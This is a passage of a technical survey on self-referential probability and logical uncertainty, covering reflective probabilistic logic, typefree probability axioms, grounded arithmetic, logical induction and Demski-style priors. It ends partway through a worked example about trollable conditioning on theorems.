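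Another reader objected that the implication holds in only one direction, since a principle that certifies statements about Pr is of little use if those statements can be false. The weak converse answers most of this objection. If P gives a statement "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" positive probability, the actual value P(φ) lies in that interval. The authors compared the remaining error to the rounding of decimal numbers in a computer, where a careful programmer never relies on exact equality.

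*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a more serious limitation, that a reflective P must assign probability 0 to the conjunction of its own coherence and an inner reflection principle. The proof is short for the inner version of the principle above. P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1". In any completion where Pr is coherent and satisfies the principle, if Pr(G) < 1, then Pr assigns probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(G) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) = 1, a contradiction. This result also ruled out a plan to give the inner principle a small initial probability and then strengthen the reasoner by conditioning on it.

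The construction shows that a consistent reasoner can describe its own probabilities almost exactly, which a language cannot do for its own truths. But an accurate description of one's beliefs does not define truth. If T is PA and P(Con(PA)) is 0.7, for example, the reflection principle ensures that the reasoner is certain that its probability for Con(PA) is about 0.7, but gives no information about whether PA is consistent. For sentences without Pr, a high probability indicates truth only if T already makes P accurate about them.

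### Axioms for a probability that applies to itself

The 2013 principle describes P from outside. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) ask which rules for such a probability could be axioms. "Typefree" means that Pr also applies to sentences that contain Pr. They keep classical logic, and their basic system, RKf, adds the following main rules to arithmetic and the rational numbers.

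- Pr assigns each sentence at most one number, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- Pr(not φ) = 1 − Pr(φ), and Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ and ψ).
- If φ does not contain Pr, then Pr(φ) = 1 exactly when φ holds.
- Necessitation: if RKf proves φ, then it also proves Pr(φ) = 1.

The third rule makes Pr agree with truth for all purely mathematical sentences. RKf therefore allows no uncertainty about Goldbach's conjecture or Con(PA), and only sentences that contain Pr can have intermediate probabilities, unless the language also has empirical vocabulary.

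Even this modest system allows very little introspection. Under the iteration principle, if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr("Pr(φ) = 1") = 1, so a reasoner who is certain of something is certain that it is certain. Adding this principle to RKf as an axiom leads to a contradiction, which can be derived using a sentence λ equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1".

1. RKf proves "if Pr(λ) = 1, then not λ". By necessitation this implication has probability 1, so Pr("Pr(λ) = 1") is at most Pr(not λ).
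2. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By the iteration principle, Pr("Pr(λ) = 1") = 1, so Pr(not λ) = 1 and Pr(λ) = 0. This contradicts the supposition, so Pr(λ) is not 1.
3. But that is what λ states, so the system has proved λ. By necessitation, it also proves Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

RKf is also inconsistent with the rule that a reasoner who is not certain of φ is certain that it is not: if Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr("Pr(φ) < 1") = 1. But RKf is consistent with the converse of the iteration principle, under which a reasoner who is certain that it is certain of φ is certain of φ.

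Cieśliński and colleagues also rule out a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial, that the probability of φ, given that Pr(φ) = a, is a. If Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false, so the probability of λ given that Pr(λ) = 1 is 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. The principle can therefore hold only if "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 0. Since "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to "not λ", "not λ" would also have probability 0, and Pr(λ) would be 1. Necessitation would then give "Pr(λ) = 1" probability 1, which is a contradiction.

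These contradictions depend on using the principles as axioms, so that necessitation applies to them. Some interpretations of Pr may still satisfy the iteration principle for every sentence. Similarly, in the 2013 construction, P satisfies the reflection principle but cannot assign probability 1 to its general statement.

A stronger system, RKσ, uses the real numbers and adds the Gaifman condition for Pr. It is consistent but ω-inconsistent. The proof of ω-inconsistency adapts an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. It uses a sentence γ that is equivalent to "for some n, Pr(An) is not 1", where A0 is γ and each A(n+1) is "Pr(An) = 1".

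Suppose γ is false. Then Pr(An) = 1 for every n. Since A1, A2, A3, ... all have probability 1, the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to "all of A1, A2, A3, ... hold", which is equivalent to "not γ". But A0 is γ and also has probability 1, a contradiction. So RKσ proves γ. Necessitation then yields A1, A2, A3 and so on in turn. The system therefore proves that Pr(An) is not 1 for some n, and also proves Pr(An) = 1 for each particular n.

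Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as inconsistency. They recommend RKf, whose theorems are all true of the ordinary numbers for a suitable choice of Pr. When the Gaifman condition applies to a probability that can refer to itself, it leaves only nonstandard models, which it was meant to exclude.

Other philosophers construct such probabilities from theories of truth. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) repeatedly re-evaluate every sentence, using the previous round's results to interpret "true". They define a sentence's probability as how often it comes out true. A liar sentence alternates between true and false, so over a long finite run its frequency approaches 1/2. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some sentences only a range of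 probabilities. It also argues that principles about probability should use a truth predicate to move between sentences and their names.

### Giving up classical logic

Tarski's theorem assumes classical logic, so another way to avoid it is to change the logic. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay co-written by Abram Demski, uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values can be any real number from 0 to 1. A liar sentence gets the value 1/2, and True(φ) can have the same value as φ. Greg Restall found in 1994 that this approach fails when sentences can quantify over all numbers. In this logic, joining n copies of a sentence with value 1 − d gives a conjunction with value 1 − nd, or 0 if that is negative. Restall's sentence R amounts to "for some n, n copies of R joined together are false". If R has value 1, so does every such conjunction, but then R must have value 0. If R has any lower value,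 enough copies bring the conjunction down to 0, but then R must have value 1.

The essay gives R a value infinitesimally below 1, much like Pr(G), and lets n range only up to some fixed infinite number. But it acknowledges that this may rebuild Tarski's hierarchy, in which each theory defines truth only for smaller ones.

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL, gives up the assumption that every sentence is true or false. *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) proposed a logic that permits any recursive definition, including L ≡ not L. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) developed it into grounded arithmetic, in which certain rules apply to a term only if it provably has a value. A definition such as f(0) = f(0) + 1 would make PA inconsistent, because no number is its own successor. In grounded arithmetic, the computation of f(0) never ends, so f(0)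 has no value and the definition implies nothing about numbers.

Sentences work the same way. In classical logic, we assume the liar sentence L, derive "not L", and conclude by contradiction that L is false, and therefore true. Grounded arithmetic allows proof by contradiction only after a proof of "L or not L", which for the liar would first require a proof of L or of "not L". Neither is available, so the contradiction never arises.

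*Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) extends this approach to a system with quantifiers, reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA). It defines a truth predicate for the whole language of RGA within RGA. Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true according to this predicate, and every formula that is true in RGA's sense is provable. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the results, including the consistency of RGA.

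This defines truth in a narrower sense than Tarski's. Ford (2026) explains in *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* that "for all n, R(n)" is true in RGA when the system's proof search finds a single derivation that works for an arbitrary n, and false when it refutes R(n) for a particular n. A program can therefore list all the truths of RGA by searching for proofs, which is impossible for the truths of ordinary arithmetic, or even for just the true statements of the form "program P runs forever".

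For some program that runs forever, RGA can prove for each n that the program has not halted by step n, but the statement that it never halts is neither true nor false in RGA. In ordinary arithmetic, that statement is true. Ford's predicate therefore expresses a form of provability. It can count as a truth predicate because RGA gives no truth value to statements that this form of provability does not settle.

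*Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) restores definite answers to general questions through a system called OGA, which has an extra rule that gives a universal statement a definite answer if each of its instances has one. In *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory* (2026), Ford notes that a certificate that a question has an answer then no longer guarantees that the system can find the answer. A program can still list OGA's theorems, but not its truths, and OGA's Gödel sentence has a truth value even though OGA can neither prove nor refute it.

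## 2016: Logical induction and what its prices measure

A reasoner that revises its probabilities forever still has to act on its current ones, and limit-computability alone does not make those any good. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that applies while the probabilities are still being revised as well as in the limit. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a bet on it, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit against these prices while risking only a limited amount.

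The standard relaxes the requirement in an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if your betting odds break those laws, a bookmaker can offer you a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses you money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can do the same to anyone unsure of it by betting on it. To avoid every Dutch book, you would have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers that are polynomial-time programs.

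### The criterion

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n, with each set containing the previous day's. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, a market sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The market has to buy and sell shares at these prices.

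A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices through day n. Continuity rules out buying one share if the price is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise, but a trader can buy (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling. A trader does not need to determine which sentences are true. For instance, it can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

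Because a trader's shares must be valued before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true. Early on, plausible worlds can be badly wrong about arithmetic, because the definition treats a sentence that starts with a quantifier as a single unit. A world can make "for all n, R(n)" true and R(7) false until the deductive process lists the implication between them. The worlds that are never ruled out correspond to the completions of PA.

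A trader exploits the market if the total value of its cash and shares is bounded below but not above across all days and all worlds plausible on those days. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose, for example, that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the theorem on day 100, the trader can have lost at most $49.50 before then in any plausible world. From day 100 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents per day without limit, and the trader therefore exploits the market.

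### How to set the prices

The construction first combines all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by running every program with every polynomial time limit, and treating a program that runs out of time as making no trade. For each trader and each whole number b, we make a copy of the trader that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than $b in any plausible world. The b-th copy of the k-th trader gets weight 1/2^(k+b), and the weighted sum of all the copies is the combined trader. It can lose at most $2, and if any efficient trader exploits the market, then so does the combined trader.

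The market must now set prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit. Given a list of prices, one for each sentence the trader might trade, we add to each price the number of shares of that sentence the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell. Results above 1 become 1, and results below 0 become 0. For a trader that buys 0.6 − x shares of a single sentence at price x, this rule changes every price to 0.6, where the trader makes no trades.

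Because strategies are continuous, the adjustment rule is too, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader can buy a sentence only if its price is 1, since otherwise the rule would raise the price. Likewise, it can sell only at a price of 0. Neither trade can profit in any world. A program cannot always find the exact fixed point, but it can search through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. The combined trader then gains less than $1 in total, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. This proves Theorem 3.6.1 of the paper, that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

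The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees include no time bounds. By Proposition 5.5.1, no program can compute, for each theorem and each ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. If one could, we could decide whether PA proves any given sentence by searching both for a proof and for a day, later than the computed one for some ε, when the price is at or below 1 − ε. The criterion also allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Theorem 4.6.1 shows that a logical inductor with all its prices set to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor.

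### Why a price is not the chance of a proof

The price of φ is not the chance that PA eventually proves φ, for the same reason that a coherent probability is not the chance of a proof. PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so if prices were chances of proof, both sentences would have a price of 0. A trader could then buy a share of each every day for nothing. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so each pair of shares is worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market.

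Garrabrant and colleagues show that a share can contribute to a guaranteed profit even if it never pays out by itself. Their example uses two sentences φ and ψ such that PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The opportunity for such profits forces the prices of undecided sentences to respect the logical relations between them.

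Two theorems state how well they fit. Theorem 4.1.1 says that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept moving between values below 0.4 and values above 0.6, a trader could buy one share below 0.4, sell it above 0.6, and repeat. It would make at least 20 cents per round in every world while never holding more than one share. (The actual proof uses a continuous version of this strategy.)

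The limiting prices, P∞, are coherent (Theorem 4.1.2). If PA proves φ but the price of φ settles at 0.9, a trader can wait for the theorem to appear and then make about 10 cents a day. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles below the sum of their separate prices, a trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" and sell a share each of φ and ψ every day. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the difference in price.

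The limiting price is therefore 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every sentence PA refutes. If PA settles a sentence, the sentence's earlier prices can serve as estimates of whether PA proves or refutes it, and also of whether it is true if PA is sound. Theorem 4.3.3 shows that such estimates are calibrated in the following sense. In an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that PA settles, some sentences may be priced at about 80% on their own day, which is day n for the nth sentence. If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If the proportion does not converge, as can happen when huge blocks of sentences share a truth value, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

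### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Prices that are coherent in the limit can still be very inaccurate before the relevant proofs are found. The theorems that make logical induction interesting are about the price, on day n, of the n-th sentence in a sequence, which may be long before the deductive process settles that sentence.

Theorem 4.2.1, provability induction, gives logical inductors the same guarantee that inductively coherent schemes have. If a polynomial-time program produces a sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n tends to 1. If that price were instead below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process confirmed the theorem, collect a profit of at least ε, and repeat. The wait might be very long, but the trader would never have more than $1 at risk, and its profits would grow without limit.

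If a sequence of sentences has no pattern that an efficient trader can use, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. An example is the sequence "the A(n)-th digit of π is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function of n and n, which grows extremely fast. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then, by Theorem 4.4.2, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 0.1. The price of each sentence later goes to 0 or 1. A logical inductor can first give the sensible answer of 1/10 because it is coherent only in the limit.

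Provability induction also applies to statements about consistency. For any computable function f, let c_n be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". A finite check confirms that each c_n is true, so PA proves it. Even if f grows very fast, c_n is quick to write because it contains the definition of f and the number n instead of the value f(n). The price of c_n on day n therefore tends to 1 (Theorem 4.9.2, belief in finitistic consistency).

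The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than PA (Theorem 4.9.3). If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that receives only theorems of PA still assigns probability approaching 1, as n grows, to the statement that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive by themselves, since a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would achieve the same. That program would also classify an inconsistent theory as consistent for as long as the shortest contradiction was too long for it to find. By contrast, if a program efficiently produces a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the n-th theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, however long the contradictions are (Theorem 4.9.4).

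### A program that never halts

Let q be the program that searches all PA-proofs for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. It never halts, but PA cannot prove this. We can ask a logical inductor over PA about q in two ways.

For any computable function f, such as 2^n or A(n), the inductor's price on day n for the sentence "q halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. Each of these sentences is false, and PA can refute it with a proof that traces q's first f(n) steps, so provability induction applies to the negations. Theorem 4.10.3 (learning not to anticipate halting) states this result for any efficiently computable sequence of programs that never halt, whether or not PA can prove that they don't.

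The answer is different if we ask whether q ever halts. PA does not refute "q halts". By Theorem 4.6.2 (non-dogmatism), the limiting price of a sentence is above 0 if PA does not refute it and below 1 if PA does not prove it. So "q halts" has some limiting price c strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof shows why the price of "q halts" does not go to 0, although the sentence is false. A trader starts with $1. It buys one share of "q halts" for at most 50 cents once the price is below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents once the price is below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than its $1. If the price went to 0, the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. PA never refutes "q halts", so on every day there is a plausible world in which the sentence is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's worth in those worlds would have no upper limit, so it would exploit the market.

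None of these shares would ever pay out in reality, because q never halts. The trader still counts as a success under the criterion, which is based on the trader's worth in any plausible world.

| Sentence | True? | PA's verdict | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| q halts within 1,000 steps | No | Refutes it | Tends to 0 |
| q halts within f(n) steps | No, for every n | Refutes it, for every n | Tends to 0 when we take the n-th sentence on day n |
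| q halts | No | Leaves it open | Tends to c, where 0 < c < 1 |
| q never halts | Yes | Leaves it open | Tends to 1 − c |

These limits violate the Gaifman condition, as does a probability of 0.7 for Con(PA). P∞ gives probability 0 to "q halts within k steps" for every k, but probability c to "q halts".

The weight c falls on completions that have only nonstandard models, in which q halts at a nonstandard step. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise explain that the probability of Con(PA) stays below 1 because the deductive process never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers.

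The theorems barely constrain the size of c. Theorem 4.6.4 gives a lower bound of C/2^k, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a positive constant. If "q halts" takes 1,000 bits, c could be almost anything from 0.99 down to a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. The size of c doesn't matter to someone deciding how long to wait for q, because that decision depends only on the prices of deadlines. The inductor's price for any computable deadline f(n) becomes tiny for large enough n, although the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be.

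A low price for the claim that a program halts by some deadline is not strong evidence that it runs forever, because some programs halt only after an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of these end up in the same "don't hold your breath" category as programs that never halt. But if a program efficiently produces a sequence of programs that all halt, the inductor learns the pattern, and its price for "the n-th program halts" on day n tends to 1, however long the programs run (Theorem 4.10.1).

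The same reasoning applies to Goldbach's conjecture. If PA proves it, the conjecture's price tends to 1, and if some even number is a counterexample, the price tends to 0. If the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, the price settles strictly between 0 and 1, however many even numbers the deductive process confirms. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. One that they give up is certainty in the limit about true Π1 sentences. They note that no computable method can combine it with coherence in the limit, and they cite Sawin and Demski's theorem for a related conflict.

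### True arithmetic has weight zero

P∞ is a probability measure over completions of PA. Exactly one of those completions, true arithmetic, is correct about every sentence, and P∞ assigns it probability zero. This result does not depend on the market or the traders.

**Theorem.** If computable guesses p_n converge to a P that is coherent over PA, then P gives true arithmetic weight 0.

*Proof.* Suppose that true arithmetic has weight r > 0.

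1. List all the true sentences in some order, and let C_k be the conjunction of the first k. Any other completion leaves out some true sentence, so true arithmetic is the only completion that contains every C_k. By countable additivity, P(C_k) falls towards r as k grows. Choose a k for which P(C_k) is below 1.5r, and call this conjunction C.
2. Take any sentence φ. If φ is true, then true arithmetic contains "C and φ", so P(C and φ) is at least r. That leaves less than 0.5r for "C and not φ". If φ is false, it is the other way round.
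3. At stage n, compare p_n(C and φ) with p_n(C and not φ), and guess that φ is true if the first number is larger. The limits of the two numbers differ by more than 0.5r, so from some stage on this guess is always right.

C is a single sentence, so we can build it into a program, even if we have no way of finding out which sentence it is. Computable guesses would therefore converge to the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem rules this out. ∎

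The comparison in the last two steps adapts an argument that Garrabrant and colleagues use to compare logical inductors with an ideal method of sequence prediction. The comparison works for any completion, so only limit-computable completions can have positive weight. Mercier and colleagues' mixtures, for example, put all their weight on a few limit-computable completions, each of which must contain some false sentences.

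The result may seem to conflict with Theorem 4.6.3, uniform non-dogmatism. The theorem implies that if a program can list a set of sentences and the set is consistent with PA, then P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true together, even if there are infinitely many. Ordinary non-dogmatism does not guarantee this. If each of infinitely many axioms had probability 1/2 independently of the others, their individual probabilities would satisfy ordinary non-dogmatism, but their joint probability would be 0.

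An inductor over PA gives positive weight to the set of completions that contain Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and every further sentence in that sequence. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor also gives positive weight to the set of completions that contain all the arithmetical theorems of ZFC. True arithmetic is not guaranteed positive weight in this way, because no program can list it. A program can list the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", so that theory gets positive weight even though it is false.

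A true sentence can have a high probability even though true arithmetic as a whole has weight 0. If a thousand independent sentences each have probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.00004, and true arithmetic contains infinitely many sentences. Every theorem of PA has probability 1 in the limit, and any particular true sentence that PA does not decide may have a limiting price close to 1.

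We can also raise the price of a true sentence by adding it as an assumption. By Theorem 4.7.2, conditioning a logical inductor over PA on Con(PA) produces a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA), which gives Con(PA) probability 1 in the limit. The consistency of this stronger theory then has a price strictly between 0 and 1. If we start from ZFC instead, Goodstein's theorem and every other arithmetical theorem of ZFC get probability 1 in the limit. An inductor's price for an undecided sentence therefore depends partly on which theory supplies its theorems. But no sound theory makes all true sentences likely, because every coherent limit-computable distribution gives some true Π1 sentences arbitrarily low probabilities.

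### Could traders specialise in the standard numbers?

In an online discussion of logical induction, one participant asked why some traders could not bet only on questions about the standard numbers. Such traders might push the price of Con(PA) to 1. Another participant replied that nonstandard numbers look very much like standard ones within a model of arithmetic, since no formula is true of all the standard numbers and false of all the nonstandard ones.

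In a nonstandard model of PA, no formula holds of exactly the ordinary numbers. Such a formula would violate PA's induction axiom for that formula, just as the collection of ordinary numbers violates second-order induction.

But a trader does not need such a formula to bet on the standard numbers. It could buy a share of Con(PA) every day that the price is below 0.9, and each share really is worth $1. The trader still fails to exploit the market, because on every day Con(PA) is false in some plausible world, and the trader's losses in those worlds grow with each purchase. If the price stays near 0.7 and the trader limits its losses to $7, it can buy only about ten shares and gain only about $3.

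We can't help this trader by changing the criterion to value shares only in the one world where exactly the true sentences are true, because no computable market could satisfy that criterion. Prices would still have to converge, since a trader can make money in every world by buying low and selling high if a price keeps moving up and down. And if the price of a true sentence converged to anything below 1, a trader could buy a share every day and profit without limit. The price of every sentence would therefore have to converge to its truth value, which Tarski's theorem again rules out. The original criterion is achievable partly because it also values shares in worlds with nonstandard numbers.

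### Liar sentences with a date

Prices are computable, so a sentence of arithmetic can describe them, including its own. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ_n that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents".

If traders could use discontinuous strategies, the market could not set a price. A trader could buy χ_n if its price was below 80 cents and sell it otherwise, and the market would lose money to that trader at any price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

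The price of χ_n on day n tends to 0.8 (Theorem 4.11.2, paradox resistance). Suppose it were below 0.79 on infinitely many days. On each of those days χ_n would be true, and PA would eventually prove it by computing the price. A trader could buy a share for less than 79 cents, collect $1 once PA proved χ_n, and repeat. If the price were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The theorem holds for any rational number strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8.

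The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. χ_n is true on the days when the price is just below 80 cents. By Theorem 4.3.6, which generalises the calibration result, the proportion of true sentences among χ_1, ..., χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again as n grows.

The reflective distribution of Christiano and his co-authors handled liar sentences with infinitesimals, so it had to give all its weight to nonstandard theories. Dated liar sentences don't need infinitesimals, because the price on day n is an ordinary rational number that PA can compute, and afterwards the price of χ_n goes to 0 or 1. More generally, logical inductors learn to estimate their own current prices with errors that shrink to 0 (Theorem 4.11.1), and they learn to trust their later prices in a similar approximate way.

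A liar sentence that names no date is harder. Let L be equivalent to "from some day on, the price of L stays below 1/2". PA cannot prove L, because the price of L would then tend to 1 and L would be false. PA cannot refute L either, because the price would then tend to 0 and L would be true. The limiting price of L is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, by non-dogmatism.

L is true if the limit of its price is below 1/2 and false if the limit is above 1/2, so in both cases the limit differs from L's truth value by more than 1/2. A limit of exactly 1/2 is off by 1/2 whether L is true or false. No trader can exploit this error, because the deductive process never rules out the worlds in which L has the opposite truth value.

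## 2012–2018: Priors that guess at theories and update on theorems

A Bayesian reasoner would start with a probability for every sentence and condition on each theorem as it arrives. This is simpler than a logical inductor, whose prices move because traders bet against them. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others tried to make the Bayesian approach work, and most of the difficulty came from the order in which the theorems arrive.

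### Drawing a theory at random

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), defines a prior by a random procedure. A simple grammar generates random sentences, so every sentence has some chance of coming up, and shorter ones tend to have a better chance. With PA as the starting point (Demski starts from logic alone), the procedure is:

1. Start with the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a random sentence.
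3. Keep it if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2, forever.

P(φ) is the probability that the procedure ever keeps φ.

At every stage, at least one of φ and "not φ" is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and each has a fixed positive chance of being drawn. So with probability 1 the procedure eventually keeps one of them, and it never keeps both. The result is a completion of PA, which makes P coherent. P(Con(PA)) is the probability that the draws commit the theory to Con(PA) before its negation.

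Step 3 needs a halting oracle, because a contradiction can take arbitrarily long to find. Demski's approximation runs the procedure repeatedly, searches longer for contradictions each time, and stops a run once it contains φ or "not φ". The share of runs that end with φ converges to P(φ), but the rate of convergence is unknown.

If a proof is too long to find, the approximation treats the theorem like any undecided sentence. Demski expects the probability of "for all n, φ(n)" to tend to rise as more cases turn out true, but concedes that it does not go to 1.

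Demski's prior also handles statistical information poorly. Suppose a reasoner learns that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100, and then considers one such number n, defined by a complicated formula. Q(n) should get probability 0.9, but according to *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, the prior gives it about 0.5. The procedure is about as likely to draw "not Q(n)" as Q(n), and by then it has drawn only a few such negations, far fewer than the 10^99 exceptions that the 90% figure allows.

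### Programs that list infinitely many sentences

Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant later changed step 2. In their version, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the procedure feeds random bits to a universal computer and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. It keeps the whole list if the list is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discards it. Each draw produces a given k-bit program with probability 1/2^k.

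Let L be a program that lists "0 does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1", and so on. In the original version, the single sentence Con(PA) covers all these cases, but the procedure has to discard it if it has already kept "PA is inconsistent". No earlier choice can rule out L, because every sentence on its list is a theorem, so the modified procedure keeps L with probability 1. It accepts all the standard cases at once, without a quantifier that might also range over nonstandard numbers.

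The benefit appears in the computable approximation. At stage n, the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* draws 2^n programs and runs each for 2^n steps. If L takes 20 bits, about a thousand of the billion draws at stage 30 are copies of L. Programs drawn earlier may contradict L's list, but longer checks eventually detect them. This is how Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the stage-n guess for the n-th theorem on such a list tends to 1.

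This does not pick out the standard numbers, though. The procedure can keep both L and "PA is inconsistent", because a list of the standard cases does not rule out others. The resulting completion has only nonstandard models.

The guarantee also covers only lists of theorems. PA proves every case of a true Π1 or Π2 sentence. But the cases of a Π3 sentence are Σ2 sentences, and PA leaves some true Σ2 sentences undecided. A single earlier draw can then block the whole list.

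Drawing programs does not fix the statistics either. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Programs that predict every toss soon make mistakes, and after 1,000 tosses the ones with a perfect record hold only about 1/2^881 of the group's original weight. Other programs make no predictions for the first 1,000 tosses and start at the next one. Specifying when to start takes roughly 20 bits, so these programs have far more weight, even though they have learned nothing about the coin. The argument is a sketch, because it does not rule out that programs that predict only some of the tosses could fix the problem.

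### Learning φ and learning that φ is provable

Both versions need a rule for taking in a new theorem. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* points out that adding φ to the axioms of the modified prior differs from conditioning on φ. With φ as an axiom, the procedure discards a list that contradicts φ and carries on. Conditioning on φ discards the entire run whenever it ends up with "not φ".

A reasoner could also condition on "PA proves φ" instead of φ. The two can differ in truth value. For example, Con(PA) is true, but "PA proves Con(PA)" is false. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when PA proves φ itself.

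*Naturalistic Logical Updates* argues for conditioning on provability. A reasoner should respond the same way to a proof from its own theorem prover and to good evidence that an outside computer has found one. The proposed reasoner accepts every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", some of which PA cannot prove.

Its prior again comes from random sentences, but the consistency test uses only GLS, a decidable logic of "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves" that ignores the inner structure of quantified sentences. This makes the probabilities computable. A program can follow the possible sequences of draws until the chance that neither φ nor "not φ" has come up is as small as we like.

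Demski retreated from part of this argument in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. The prior allows worlds in which the reasoner's future self has a proof of φ but "PA proves φ" is false, so conditioning on "PA proves φ" is not quite the same as conditioning on the future self having a proof of φ.

### Misleading orders of true theorems

Both kinds of conditioning have a more serious problem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that someone who announces only theorems can drive a computable reasoner's probabilities up and down forever. The proof for conditioning on the theorems themselves is mainly Garrabrant's.

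**Theorem.** Let P be computable, obey the laws of propositional logic, and give every theorem of PA positive probability. If 0 < P(x) < 1, then conditioning on some theorem of PA at least halves the odds of x.

No program that always answers can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence PA refutes. For any such program, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to D". If the answer is "no", PA proves D by tracing the program's run, so the answer should have been "yes". If the answer is "yes", PA refutes D in the same way, so the answer should have been "no".

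Now suppose that P(t | x) were above 1/2 for every theorem t. It would then be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, whose negation is a theorem. Comparing P(t | x) with 1/2 would give the impossible program, so some theorem t has P(t | x) at most 1/2. (If a program can only approximate P, the same argument gives 0.51.)

Announce "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it removes the case "x and not t" and leaves all of "not x". The odds of x go from P(x)/P(not x) to P(x and t)/P(not x), which is at most half as much. ∎

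For example, let x be Goldbach's conjecture and let t be the statement that the 10^100th digit of π is even. Suppose that t is true, and that the reasoner gives x probability 0.6 and t probability 1/2 and treats the two as independent.

| Case | Before | After "if Goldbach, then the digit is even" |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach true, digit even | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Goldbach true, digit odd | 0.3 | 0 |
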